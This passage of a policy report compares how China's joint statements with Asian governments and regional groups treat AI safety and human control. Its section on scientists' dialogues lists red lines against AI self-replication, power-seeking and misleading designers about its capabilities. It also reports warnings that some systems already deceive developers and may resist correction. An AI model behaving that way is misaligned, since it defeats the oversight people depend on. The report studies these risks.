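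In April 2025, China and Vietnam simply welcomed cooperation between their companies on 5G mobile networks. In their April 2026 statement, according to HK01's news report *中越發佈聯合聲明、簽署文件 積極推進高鐵、人工智能等領域合作* (2026), they support company cooperation on 5G and big data on condition that it complies with each country's laws and Vietnam's international commitments, and protects each side's data security, cybersecurity, economic returns and long-term interests. Vietnam almost certainly asked for the condition about international commitments, because it covers only Vietnam's. It presumably wanted to be free to refuse a Chinese supplier where a trade agreement or a promise to another partner required it.

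This is the closest thing to a safeguard in the Southeast Asian texts, and it protects data and networks. The sentence just before it, on AI, has no conditions. It commits the two governments to "actively promote" cooperation on AI and five other industries, from smart manufacturing to high-speed rail. The data condition names 5G and big data but not AI, even though the drafters had just mentioned AI. This weakens the argument that the condition also covers AI because AI services depend on both networks and data.

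Vietnam and China also extended their security language. In 2025 their vice-ministers were to share information on foreign interference, separatism and "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that both governments blame on foreign plotting. In 2026, VNA reports, the same exchange would also help safeguard economic and technological security. Because this is an intelligence channel, "technological security" here probably means protection from spies, sabotage and sanctions. It does little to address the risk of an AI model ignoring a shutdown command.

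Malaysia's changes look like hedges. The two sides would explore cooperation on semiconductors "to the extent practicable", and in the fifth paragraph they commit to respecting each other's domestic laws, regulations and policies. Neither phrase concerns AI risk. Malaysia seems to have been protecting its freedom to follow its own chip policy while Washington and Beijing competed over semiconductor supply chains, although the text gives no reason for the changes.

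The statements also differ in how partners responded to the initiatives that Beijing usually asks them to praise. All three Southeast Asian statements of 2025 mention China's initiatives on global development, security and civilisation, but with different degrees of warmth. Vietnam agreed to "appropriate cooperation" within them, Malaysia "highly commends" them and is ready to strengthen coordination, and Cambodia and China will "make every effort" to carry them out. The Vietnamese and Malaysian lists omit the Global AI Governance Initiative. By 2026, according to VNA, the Vietnamese list also included China's newer and broader Global Governance Initiative, but still nothing specific to AI.

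Vietnam and Malaysia may have declined to endorse China's principles for AI, or China may never have asked them to because it cared more about the older initiatives. The joint statements are consistent with both explanations, so the omission does not show that either government rejected the principles. Vietnam signed the agreement founding WAICO in July 2026, so it is unlikely to have objected to Chinese leadership on AI in general.

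### Cambodia's endorsement and the four questions

Cambodia's joint statement with China has a two-sentence passage on AI. In the first sentence, Cambodia "welcomes" the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced. In the second, China "welcomes" Cambodia to join the Group of Friends of International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, a group of governments that supports help for poorer states. The Initiative includes a sentence about keeping AI under human control, so Cambodia indirectly welcomed that too. None of the passages in the other statements comes closer to the subject of human control.

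The four questions from the start of the report show how little this commits anyone to.

Cambodia's welcome of the Initiative does not oblige anyone to do anything. Even if the welcome is generously read as acceptance of every line, the duty to keep AI under human control would fall on companies and laboratories, and the leading ones are not in Cambodia. The Cambodian government would only have to promote risk-based testing. China would owe Cambodia nothing in particular, although a Chinese supplier is more likely than a Cambodian laboratory to put a powerful system into a Cambodian ministry.

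The statement sets no date for its AI pledge, although it uses dates and firm verbs elsewhere. The two governments wanted to sign an upgraded free trade agreement between China and ASEAN within the year, and they "decided to establish" a regular dialogue between their foreign and defence ministers.

The statement makes an intergovernmental committee responsible for managing the relationship as a whole, so a Cambodian official could raise AI there. But the committee has no test for whether the AI pledges are being kept, and the Group of Friends is unlikely to check because it exists to build capacity.

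It is hard to say what would breach this passage. If a Chinese company sold Cambodia's customs service an AI system that its operators could not shut down, both governments would still have kept to everything in the text. Cambodia could break with it only by ceasing to welcome the Initiative, which would have political consequences in Beijing but no legal ones.

The governments arranged the statement around China's three global initiatives and put AI in the part on development, after a point on technology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. The part on security covers foreign interference, military training, online gambling and fraud, weapons proliferation and disaster relief. So the drafters treated China's principles for governing AI as help with growth, even though a good part of the Initiative is about risk.

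China still uses the Initiative as its standard text. In November 2025, more than two years after Xi announced it, China (2025) reproduced the Chinese text in a submission for a UN panel on science and technology. Endorsements like Cambodia's therefore help Chinese diplomats present the document as internationally supported, and a small state gives up almost nothing by endorsing it.

### Would a joint statement bind in law?

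Some of the language in the Malaysian text looks strong at first. The two governments "agreed" to many things and "will" do many others, and the text once refers to each state as a "Party", with a capital letter, as in a treaty. American lawyers would avoid all three terms in a text they did not intend to be binding.

The statement's other features suggest that it is not legally binding. It has no clause on entry into force, ratification, disputes or withdrawal, and it ends with Xi thanking his hosts for their hospitality and inviting them to China. It also treats the governments' agreements as separate, reporting that the two sides signed documents during the visit. Even the promise on AI laboratories is to support what universities plan to do. Under the case-by-case approach that the International Law Commission's drafters favour, a judge would very probably conclude that the statement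 is political rather than legally binding.

If China has taken on duties about AI towards any of these partners, they are more likely to be in the documents that officials signed on the same visits than in the joint statements. Malaysia and Cambodia each signed at least one such document on AI, but the joint statements give only the documents' subject, without the terms. The governments may therefore have made promises to each other that the joint statements don't include.

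### The Russian comparison

According to Xinhua's summary in China Daily's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), the leaders of China and Russia used their joint statement to support a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, with respect for national sovereignty and each country's laws. They said AI should not become a "geopolitical tool" with which certain countries maintain hegemony, and opposed those who disrupt AI supply chains "maliciously".

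That last word also appears in the Chinese version of the 2023 Initiative, and China was able to keep it in Moscow. In the Southeast Asian texts the same grievance is more general and is no longer tied to AI. Malaysia and China reject "arbitrary" tariff rises, Vietnam and China oppose hegemony and power politics, and Cambodia and China oppose exclusive "small circles". Vietnam and Malaysia export a lot to the United States and had little to gain from accusing it of malice over chips. Russia was already under heavy American sanctions, so it did not have to worry about the effect on trade.

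Russia also gave China support that Beijing could use at the UN. It expressed appreciation for China's work on a General Assembly resolution about AI capacity-building, welcomed a Chinese action plan on the same subject, and was willing to cooperate through the Group of Friends and a China–BRICS centre for AI development. Russia promised to support China as host of the 2025 World AI Conference, and China promised to support Russia as host of the Global Digital Forum. These points concern who makes the rules and who shares in the technology. The summary doesn't mention accidents, misuse or loss of control, though it may be incomplete.

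Nearly all of these themes reappeared a year later in the Chair's Statement from the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's Chinese text, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), covers the UN's central role in point 11, stable AI supply chains in point 12 and the capacity-building resolution in point 13. Point 7 covers human control, but the visiting leaders did not have to negotiate the statement.

China raised human control most readily in documents it wrote alone. It may have thought the subject belonged in global forums, which would make some sense, since a bilateral promise to Cambodia would hardly restrain a laboratory in California. But it could have promised Cambodia or Malaysia something about its own systems, such as a right to see safety tests before a government office installs one, and none of the five passages includes such a promise. The 5G and big-data clause of 2026 suggests that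 a partner can obtain conditions when it insists on them, but no partner appears to have done so for AI.

### What followed

The best-documented follow-up is with Vietnam, and most of it concerns the use of AI. On 15 April 2026, during To Lam's visit, Vietnam's science ministry and China's industry ministry signed a memorandum on information technology and digital transformation with both leaders present, according to VJST's *Vietnam and China expand Cooperation in Digital Technology* (2026). HK01 reports that Chinese and Vietnamese government departments and localities signed 32 documents during the trip, including a memorandum on training railway staff. The sentence in the joint statement that mentions AI also provides for a working group, but its subject is industrial and supply chains.

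Two days later To Lam toured the China-ASEAN Countries Artificial Intelligence Application Cooperation Center in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, the Chinese region that borders Vietnam. A photograph in *Vietnam leader's China visit helps cement traditional ties* (Cao, Zhang and Shi, 2026) shows him trying on AI-powered translation glasses there. The centre's name suggests that the neighbours want AI applications from each other. Guangxi's data bureau has since been working on AI cooperation with Vietnamese localities. In VietNamNet's *China's Guangxi fosters AI cooperation with Vietnamese localities* (2026), the bureau says it is acting on the leaders' common understanding, and that To Lam had asked for more AI cooperation with the border provinces in particular. This is some evidence that leaders' meetings lead local officials to act, even when the joint statement's sentence on AI only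 lists industries.

VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, proposed closer cooperation in AI research, testing and safety assessment at a China-ASEAN ministerial meeting in Nanning in September 2026. He wanted research institutes, universities and companies to share risk assessment methods and experience with technical standards. He also thought developers should take account of local languages and cultures when they test a system. This matters in practice for Vietnam because a safety filter that works well in Chinese or English may miss a dangerous request in Vietnamese.

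Minh also said that, in Vietnam's view, AI must serve people and must not replace "human authority and responsibility". This resembles the Chinese pledge of human control, but Chinese officials mean that humankind should stay in charge of AI, while Minh's wording suggests that a particular person, such as an official or doctor, should make decisions and answer for them. A hospital that let a program choose which patients to treat, and could switch it off at any time, could meet the Chinese standard but not Minh's.

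His remarks represent only one government's position, but they show that a lack of Vietnamese interest was not why the April statement left out AI safety. Vietnam already had an AI law, a decree to enforce it and a national strategy to 2030. Its officials also had a concrete request to make of China. A future joint statement could take up that request in one sentence, for example by naming two laboratories to run joint safety tests and the month in which they would publish the results.

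Readers can check China's April 2025 joint statements with Malaysia and Cambodia partly by whether the laboratory planned by Peking University and the University of Malaya exists and whether Cambodia has joined the Group of Friends. Both are easier to verify than any statement about human control. But neither text includes a budget, an opening date or a number of training places for AI, so a slow start would not contradict either one. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where governments signed the WAICO agreement, which has its own members and duties.

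## How do Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore deal with China on AI safety?

The governments of Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore have agreed very little with China on AI safety, and the joint texts described here contain no pledge of human control. One might expect them to have obtained more than Cambodia or Malaysia did, because each has set up or announced a government-backed AI safety institute and trades heavily with China. All four also have close ties to Washington and have joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition. Chinese and foreign scientists went a good deal further when they met without their governments.

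| State | Main official channel with China | What the governments have put in writing on AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Three-way summit with South Korea, last held in May 2024 | Two paragraphs in the summit declaration | A later summit; a bilateral AI dialogue |
| South Korea | Three leaders' meetings since November 2025; a ministers' dialogue on information technology | A memorandum on digital technology; minutes of the ministers' dialogue | Any agreed sentence on safety |
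| Singapore | Digital Policy Dialogue, since 2024 | General cooperation on digital policy and AI governance | Shared tests or reporting of incidents |
| India | Leaders' and foreign ministers' meetings since October 2024 | Nothing on AI safety in the accounts of the 2024 and 2025 meetings | Any bilateral AI channel |

### Two paragraphs from the Seoul summit of 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Fumio met Chinese Premier Li Qiang in Seoul on 27 May 2024. Their *Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in two of its 38 paragraphs.

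In paragraph 31, the three governments recognize the growing importance of cooperation in science and technology, including AI, and say they "will strive to resume" two ministerial meetings, on science and on information technology. In paragraph 32, they note the need to deal promptly with AI's possible effects on people's daily lives, and "the importance of mutual communication on AI". They also note that South Korea contributed to global governance aimed at "safe, secure, trustworthy, innovative, inclusive, and responsible AI" by hosting the AI Seoul Summit earlier that month.

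By the four tests used throughout this report, these paragraphs require almost nothing. The three governments only have to try to restart two meetings, so they could break their word only by not trying. Neither meeting has a date or needs to discuss safety. The effects on "daily lives" are unspecified, and could include job losses, fake videos or a system that nobody can switch off.

They were much more specific about other subjects in the same declaration. They set targets for 2030 of 40 million visits a year between their countries and 30,000 participants in a student exchange programme, and they promised "robust and effective measures" against illegal fishing. They also adopted separate joint statements on pandemics and intellectual property, and could have done the same for AI. The section of the declaration headed "Disaster Relief and Safety" covers terrorism, fraud and drugs, but not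 AI.

The verb "note" probably also let Li acknowledge his host's work on AI in the trilateral declaration without accepting the agreements made at the Seoul AI summit. China had attended that summit a few days earlier but had not joined the ministers' statement, which 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed. China Daily (2024) reported that Li's own remarks in Seoul presented AI as a "frontier area" for cooperation, alongside the digital and green economies.

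In paragraph 38, the leaders looked forward to a tenth summit in Japan, and in paragraph 11 they promised to meet regularly "without hiatus". Their previous summit had been in December 2019. The three foreign ministers met in Tokyo in March 2025. But that November, Japan's new prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the conditions for a three-way leaders' meeting did not exist.

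Relations between China and Japan had not recovered by late 2026. In September, *The region has no table, Korea must rekindle the trilateral* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, described them as the worst since the two countries normalized relations in 1972, with Beijing imposing sanctions and suspending people-to-people exchanges. It urged Seoul to rebuild three-way cooperation with China and Japan through the permanent secretariat that the three governments set up in 2011. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, also called for closer three-way cooperation (The Korea Herald, *FM Cho calls for stronger S. Korea-China-Japan cooperation for regional peace*, 2026). The leaders of Japan and China both attended a regional summit on 17 November but did not meet (Nippon.com, *(Update) Japan, China Leaders Do Not Meet at ASEAN Plus 3 Summit*, 2026).

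The one text in which China and Japan jointly recognized the importance of talking about AI has not led to regular talks, because a dispute unrelated to AI stopped them. This is a weakness of handling AI safety at general summits, where disputes over other issues can delay it. Japan has meanwhile worked on AI safety mostly with countries other than China. It led the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023, and its safety institute belongs to an international network that includes South Korea's and Singapore's institutes but not China's.

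### South Korea: three summits and a memorandum

South Korea has improved its relations with China without bringing AI safety into them. President Lee Jae Myung and Xi Jinping have met three times since Lee took office in 2025, most recently in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026.

Xi Jinping and South Korean President Lee Jae-myung first met on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, where their governments signed six memoranda. Asia Business Daily's *First Korea-China Summit... Six Inter-Ministerial MOUs Signed* lists among them a five-year economic plan and arrangements on trade in services and start-ups. At their second meeting, on 5 January 2026 in Beijing, Xi offered to expand cooperation in AI, green industries and services for the elderly, according to MLex's *China, South Korea pledge deeper economic cooperation at presidents' meeting* (2026), which relied on Xinhua.

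South Korea's account of the Beijing meeting, the Office of the President's *Outcomes of Korea-China Summit* (2026), covers fishing, structures in the sea between the two countries and Korea's gift of a pair of stone lions to China, but does not mention AI. Ministries signed 14 memoranda that day. One, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Signs MOUs with China*, covers the spread of digital technology and "digital inclusion", meaning help for people who lack access or skills. AI could fit under either, but mainly as a service to extend to more people.

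The memorandum led to a strategic dialogue on information technology, which the two ministries held in Beijing on 24 August 2026, the first in eight years. Global Times' *China, South Korea resume ICT dialogue after 8 years* (2026) lists its topics as next-generation technology, inclusion and radio spectrum. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, suggested that the two countries explore setting up an exchange mechanism for advanced technologies such as AI. This suggestion is the closest Beijing and Seoul have come to an official AI channel. Li linked it to building strategic trust, and separately suggested that the two countries uphold international standards and digital rules together. Neither country's press reported him mentioning safety. His Korean counterpart, Bae Kyung-hoon, said he hoped the dialogue would become regular.

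The two ministers also signed minutes of the meeting, according to *時隔8年 中韓重啟信息通信合作部長級戰略對話* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Signed minutes can be legally binding. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that minutes signed by foreign ministers were an international agreement because they recorded commitments as well as discussion. The same reasoning would apply here if the minutes contained a promise about AI, but the public remarks suggest they more likely record topics and hopes.

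Foreign ministers were no more specific. When Wang Yi visited Seoul in August, he named AI as a possible "new growth point", and Cho listed it among fields for deeper exchange, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Holds Talks with ROK Foreign Minister Cho Hyun* (2026). Wang then held a strategic dialogue with Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac. The ministry's account, *Wang Yi Holds Strategic Dialogue with ROK National Security Adviser Wi Sung-lac* (2026), covers North Korea, Japan and China's hope that Seoul will not take sides between the great powers, rather than AI risk.

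The Shenzhen summit in November followed the same pattern. Xi told Lee that the two countries should use their free trade agreement to build "a collaborative ecosystem" for industries such as AI, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for advancing steady, sound development of China-ROK relations* (2026). Negotiators had just substantially concluded the agreement's second phase. The Korean side's account, in The Korea Times' *Lee asks for Xi's 'constructive role' over Korean Peninsula issues* (2026), is mainly about North Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee tells Xi that peace on Korean Peninsula serves shared interests* also covers trade and tourism.

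Lee spoke about AI in Shenzhen to Koreans living in China and to business leaders. *Lee urges APEC action on supply chains, critical minerals*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that he wants "mutually beneficial cooperation models" with China in AI, renewable energy and biotechnology. He also warns that AI could split the world economy if only leading countries and companies cooperate on it, which is close to China's own argument about access for poorer countries. The two presidents seem to agree most readily that more people should have AI, and neither government has reported that they discussed how to stop it.

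Lee has understandable reasons not to press Xi on AI safety. He needs Xi's help with North Korea and has limited time in each meeting. South Korean companies also make memory chips that American AI companies depend on, so a conversation about controlling AI could soon become one about export controls. But Seoul does discuss AI with other governments. Shin Dong-min, director of the foreign ministry's AI diplomacy division, met a Japanese counterpart in Tokyo on 5 February 2026. *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it the first meeting of its kind. A director-level meeting is easy to arrange and attracts hardly any attention, but there is no public record of Shin's division holding one with Beijing.

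South Korea can impose duties on Chinese AI companies through its AI Basic Act, a domestic law in force since January 2026 that covers foreign companies serving Korean users. The Act requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, and requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage risks. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year, so the duties are weaker at first than they look.

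In an earlier example, South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its chatbot in February 2025. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, and the app returned in April after the company changed its practices. The case concerned privacy rather than loss of control, but it led a Chinese company to correct a breach within about ten weeks, which no joint statement on AI has achieved. Beijing would find it awkward to object to such action in principle, because under its own 2023 Initiative AI suppliers should obey the host country's laws.

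### Singapore and India

Singapore has the most suitable official channel of the four. Its digital ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a Digital Policy Dialogue in 2024 on AI governance and data flows between the two countries. The dialogue lets Singapore's officials talk to people who write China's rules, and not only to diplomats. China has also invited Singapore into WAICO.

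Governments usually describe such a dialogue by listing its topics, and Singapore and China have not published any shared test, threshold or duty to report accidents. Their domestic guidance suggests that they could agree on one. In January 2026 Singapore issued a voluntary governance framework for AI agents that advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools it can access, to keep named people accountable, and to have a person approve important actions. China's guidelines of May 2026 cover much the same ground. The two governments could choose one requirement from the overlap, for instance that a company must show that its agent stops when told to, and have their laboratories test the same systems against it.

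Singapore would have a direct interest in the results. AI Singapore, the country's national research programme, built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba's model has a hidden weakness, that version of SEA-LION may have it too.

India and China have endorsed the same statements on AI only in larger groups, such as the Bletchley summit, the SCO and BRICS. Their relations were frozen for four years after soldiers died in a border clash in 2020, and India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps that year. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Xi resumed formal talks in Kazan in October 2024, after a border agreement, and met again in Tianjin in August 2025. The published results of Wang Yi's visit to Delhi that same month cover flights, visas, border trade, river data and the boundary. Neither AI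 safety nor human control appears in the two governments' accounts of these meetings.

India and China only recently restored direct flights, so they are unlikely to start by inspecting each other's AI models. They also have less to disagree about in public than one might think, since both want room to develop the technology. "Innovation over restraint" is one of the seven principles in the AI governance guidelines that India published in November 2025, and China's standards committee TC260 also puts innovation first. The Indian guidelines also ask for human oversight, so Delhi could agree to a short joint sentence on human control with almost no concession.

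India has found a way to use Chinese AI without an agreement. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. An Indian operator could then switch the model off at any time, but it would have to check the model's safety itself, with no right to the Chinese developer's test results.

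### What the scientists agreed

Diplomats call meetings between governments "track one" and meetings between private experts "track two". Track-two participants can speak without government instructions, and governments can ignore the results without embarrassment. Two track-two efforts have dealt with loss of human control over AI in detail.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. The conveners included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Their first statement called for governments to register the most capable models and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

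The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most concrete text. Its signatories proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross:

1. copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. acting to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
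5. consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four.

The first, second and fifth of these are about human control in its broadest sense, and they are much easier to apply than "always under human control". For example, a tester can give a model access to a server and see whether it copies itself there. The others depend on the fifth, because test results are unreliable if a model hides its abilities. Some terms are still hard to apply. "Unduly" is a matter of judgement, and the ban on self-improvement without explicit approval depends on how much approval is enough. A manager who approves a month of automated research in one click has arguably met that condition. The question has become harder now that AI companies use their models to help build the next ones.

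At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists considered what governments would need if a red line were crossed, including agreements on emergency preparedness and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, scientists at a fourth meeting warned that some systems already showed signs of deceiving their developers. They asked governments to require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and to agree on red lines that others could verify.

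In April 2025 the Singaporean government hosted over 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff from American AI companies and Chinese universities. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua helped plan the meeting with Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. In May the government published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The document divides safety research into three parts. The first is assessing risk, including how likely a system is to escape control. The second is building systems that reliably do what their designers intended. The third, which the document calls control, is monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong, and it includes research on systems that might resist correction. The participants looked for subjects where rivals would gain by cooperating. For example, a company can share a better way to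 detect that a model is lying without giving away the commercial advantage it might lose by sharing its training methods.

In their diplomatic pledges, officials promise to "ensure" that AI remains under human control, but the agenda lists the methods for doing so among unsolved research problems. A government that took both seriously would commit money and laboratory time to those methods before promising control.

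### Personal signatures and official texts

The scientists signed the Dialogues' statements as individuals. Their universities and companies are listed only to identify them, and no government is responsible for the content. Singapore's government hosted and published the Singapore Consensus, but the document summarizes what researchers think is worth studying and creates no duties for Singapore or anyone else.

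Some participants are close to their governments. Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute, and Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. They can carry ideas into official discussions, and Beijing presumably has no objection to their attending, but a signature from one of them doesn't mean that Chinese policy has changed. The organizers of these meetings also tend to invite people who already worry about loss of control, so agreement among participants is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers believe.

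The Dialogues also mainly involve Chinese, North American and European scientists. They do little to connect China with Japan or India, and Beijing's suspension of exchanges with Japan suggests that political disputes can disrupt private contacts too. Singapore has benefited most, as a host that both sides trust. Tegmark told Wired that Singapore knows it will not build the most powerful AI, so it has an interest in getting the countries that will to talk to each other.

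The phrase "human control" in the official texts did not come from these meetings. It was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in the same month as the first Dialogue but before the Dialogue's statement came out. No joint text between China and any of these four governments repeats the red lines.

The ministers' statement from the Seoul AI summit, two months after the Beijing meeting, is the closest match to the scientists' red lines in a text agreed by governments. Its list of severe risks includes "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", which is very close to the first red line. Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore all endorsed the statement, but China did not. The scientists may have influenced the wording, but the drafters could easily have taken the idea from researchers in the United States and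 Britain, who were already testing models for autonomous replication.

The nearest Chinese text is a domestic one, the first safety framework from the standards committee TC260, published six months after the Beijing meeting. It lists the subjects of the first two red lines as possible dangers but does not forbid them. By the autumn of 2024, the four governments and TC260 had each described the same danger in similar words, but in separate documents. No document that China shares with Japan, South Korea, India or Singapore has yet combined the two descriptions.

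## What have ASEAN, the SCO, BRICS and APEC agreed with China?

China belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), BRICS and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and holds a yearly summit with ASEAN. Every member of these groups has to accept a joint text, so a single government can keep out a phrase that all the others want. The SCO has ten members, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since added Indonesia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and others. APEC has 21 members and is the only one of the four groups that includes the United States.

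None of the passages in the table contains the words "human control". The closest term is "controllability", which the SCO's leaders used in Tianjin in September 2025. All seven texts are non-binding.

| Group | Text | Closest wording to human control | Is the US a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN and China | Joint statement on a digital ecosystem, October 2024 | Exchange of best practices in AI "safety and governance" | No |
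| BRICS | Rio de Janeiro declaration, July 2025 | Governance of AI should "mitigate potential risks" | No |
| SCO, without India | Leaders' declaration on AI, September 2025 | "Safe and responsible AI" | No |
| SCO | Tianjin Declaration, September 2025 | "Safety, controllability, reliability" and four other qualities | No |
| APEC | AI Initiative for 2026–2030, November 2025 | A safe, accessible and trustworthy AI ecosystem | Yes |
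| APEC | Chengdu forum statement, July 2026 | "Safety-first" development of AI | Yes |
| APEC | Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | "Human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" | Yes |

### ASEAN: one sentence, then a year

ASEAN and China adopted a joint statement on a digital ecosystem (ASEAN, 2024) when Premier Li Qiang met the ASEAN leaders in Vientiane on 10 October 2024. In its one sentence on AI, the two sides agree to help each other exchange "best practices in artificial intelligence principles, development, safety and governance". Vietnam and Malaysia did not mention AI safety in their own statements with China six months later.

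The leaders "agreed to take" this and other measures, and they call themselves "Parties", as states do in a treaty. But they agreed to act "according to the will, capacity and needs of all Parties", so a government could cite a lack of will as its reason for exchanging nothing. They mention the meeting of digital ministers as one place to continue the work, but do not ask the ministers for a report.

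Laos, which chaired ASEAN that year, also issued a chairman's statement summarising the summit. In it, ASEAN and China "noted" the Global AI Governance Initiative and a Chinese plan for AI capacity-building, and looked forward to more cooperation (ASEAN, 2024). To "note" an initiative is to acknowledge it without approving it, as in the Seoul declaration that May. The leaders used the same verb for China's global initiatives on security and civilisation. Cambodia went further on its own in April 2025 and welcomed the AI Initiative. ASEAN probably could not have done so, since it works by consensus and some members, the Philippines above all, have serious disputes with China.

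In the same sentence, the leaders, including Li, noted ASEAN's own *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. China thus acknowledged the guide without adopting it.

ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the guide in February 2024. It is voluntary advice for organizations that design or use AI outside the military. One of its main steps is to decide how much a person should be involved in each decision. The organization estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, then chooses whether a person decides with the system's advice, a person supervises and steps in when something goes wrong, or the system decides alone. A hospital would normally choose the first option for a diagnosis, while an online shop could safely choose the last for recommending shoes.

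The ASEAN guide is much more exact than "always under human control", because a particular organization has to assign a particular person. It is also more permissive. Read literally, the Chinese phrase might rule out any system that runs with nobody watching, whereas ASEAN's ministers accept one that can do little harm. The guide's weakness is that organizations grade their own risks and nobody checks the result. It was also written with ordinary commercial software in mind, and a supervisor who can "step in" is of little help against a model that resists being corrected.

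At the Manila summit on 16 November 2026, China and ASEAN named 2027 the Year of AI cooperation. Global Times (2026) lists outcome documents on energy, forestry, and the fifth anniversary of the two sides' strategic partnership, but none on AI.

In an earlier themed year, the 2024 Year of People-to-People Exchanges, China and ASEAN held an education week, a media week and youth programmes, and their leaders adopted a joint statement on the subject. A joint statement on AI in 2027 is therefore quite possible, though it would probably focus on the use of AI. Li offered ASEAN "AI plus" cooperation, which means applying AI to one industry after another, and Global Times gives examples of this. A disease control centre in Guangxi runs a bilingual platform with neighbouring Vietnamese provinces to detect outbreaks early. In Laos and Cambodia, growers of tropical crops have begun to use a system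 that combines satellite images, drones and sensors in the ground.

Xu Liping, a Southeast Asia specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that governance would be the other main area for breakthroughs. He expects ASEAN countries to take part in "China's efforts" to build international mechanisms, which is a smaller role than writing rules together. ASEAN governments could instead add their own requests to the programme. Vietnam has already made one in Nanning in September, when its deputy science minister proposed shared methods of risk assessment.

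China and ASEAN make binding agreements with each other on trade. Their upgraded free trade agreement, which extends to the digital economy, was due to enter into force on 1 December 2026. They have also negotiated for years over a code of conduct for the South China Sea, and the Philippine foreign secretary said on the eve of the Manila summit that the parties had provisionally agreed about 80 percent of the draft. ASEAN members want that code because it would restrain China, but they have shown no comparable wish to restrain Chinese AI. Officials cooperate on technology under five-year plans of action, which are work programmes rather than treaties. The current plan covers 2026–2030.

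### The SCO and the missing signatory

At Tianjin on 1 September 2025, the SCO's leaders addressed AI in a declaration devoted to it and in a passage of their general summit text, the Tianjin Declaration. The website Geopolitechs has published both in English, attributing them to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

The AI declaration opens its list of commitments firmly, with "the member states will take the following actions", but most of the actions are to support, welcome or promote something. The leaders support a central role for the United Nations and welcome a resolution on capacity-building that China sponsored there. They want to connect their AI infrastructure, train specialists and find investment, and say twice that this is "on a voluntary basis". On safety, they would coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, "develop safe and responsible AI", and keep "a balance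 between development and security", a pairing Chinese officials use at home.

The general Tianjin Declaration has less on AI but comes closer to pledging human control. Its signatories promise to "jointly guard against the risks of AI technologies" and to keep improving AI's "safety, controllability, reliability" and four other qualities, from transparency to fairness. The first three are China's standard trio in a different order. As in Chinese, "controllability" does not specify who controls the AI. In the SCO it is most likely the state, because the members tie their AI cooperation to national sovereignty and several of them closely monitor what their citizens read online.

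The promise to improve controllability would also be hard to break, because a member could keep it by making its systems slightly easier to supervise, and no one measures this. Any specific tasks are more likely to be in a roadmap for AI cooperation that SCO officials completed in Chengdu in June 2025, which the leaders said they wanted to implement.

The AI declaration's opening names nine states: Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, China, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. India is the only SCO member missing, although Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the summit. The drafters gave no reason. The omission was probably not a clerical error, because the names follow the order of the Russian alphabet, which would put India second, and somebody would have noticed a gap there in such a short list.

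India more probably stayed out on purpose, as it has done before. The Tianjin Declaration lists the states that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and India is not among them. The SCO's charter lets interested members go ahead with a project without the others.

Two explanations for India's absence from the AI declaration seem better than an objection to its safety language, which was probably not the reason. India had accepted "controllability" in the general declaration, and the nine signatories left that term out of the AI declaration. First, the AI declaration singles out for praise Chinese capacity-building schemes, a Russian conference called AI Journey and a UN resolution on Central Asia, while India was preparing its own global AI summit for February 2026. Second, the signatories, including China and Pakistan, undertake to link their AI infrastructure and align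 their standards. India bans many Chinese apps and has long objected to a Belt and Road corridor through territory it claims from Pakistan, so linked data centres would have been hard to accept. The second explanation fits India's past conduct more closely, but neither is confirmed.

### BRICS and Central Asia

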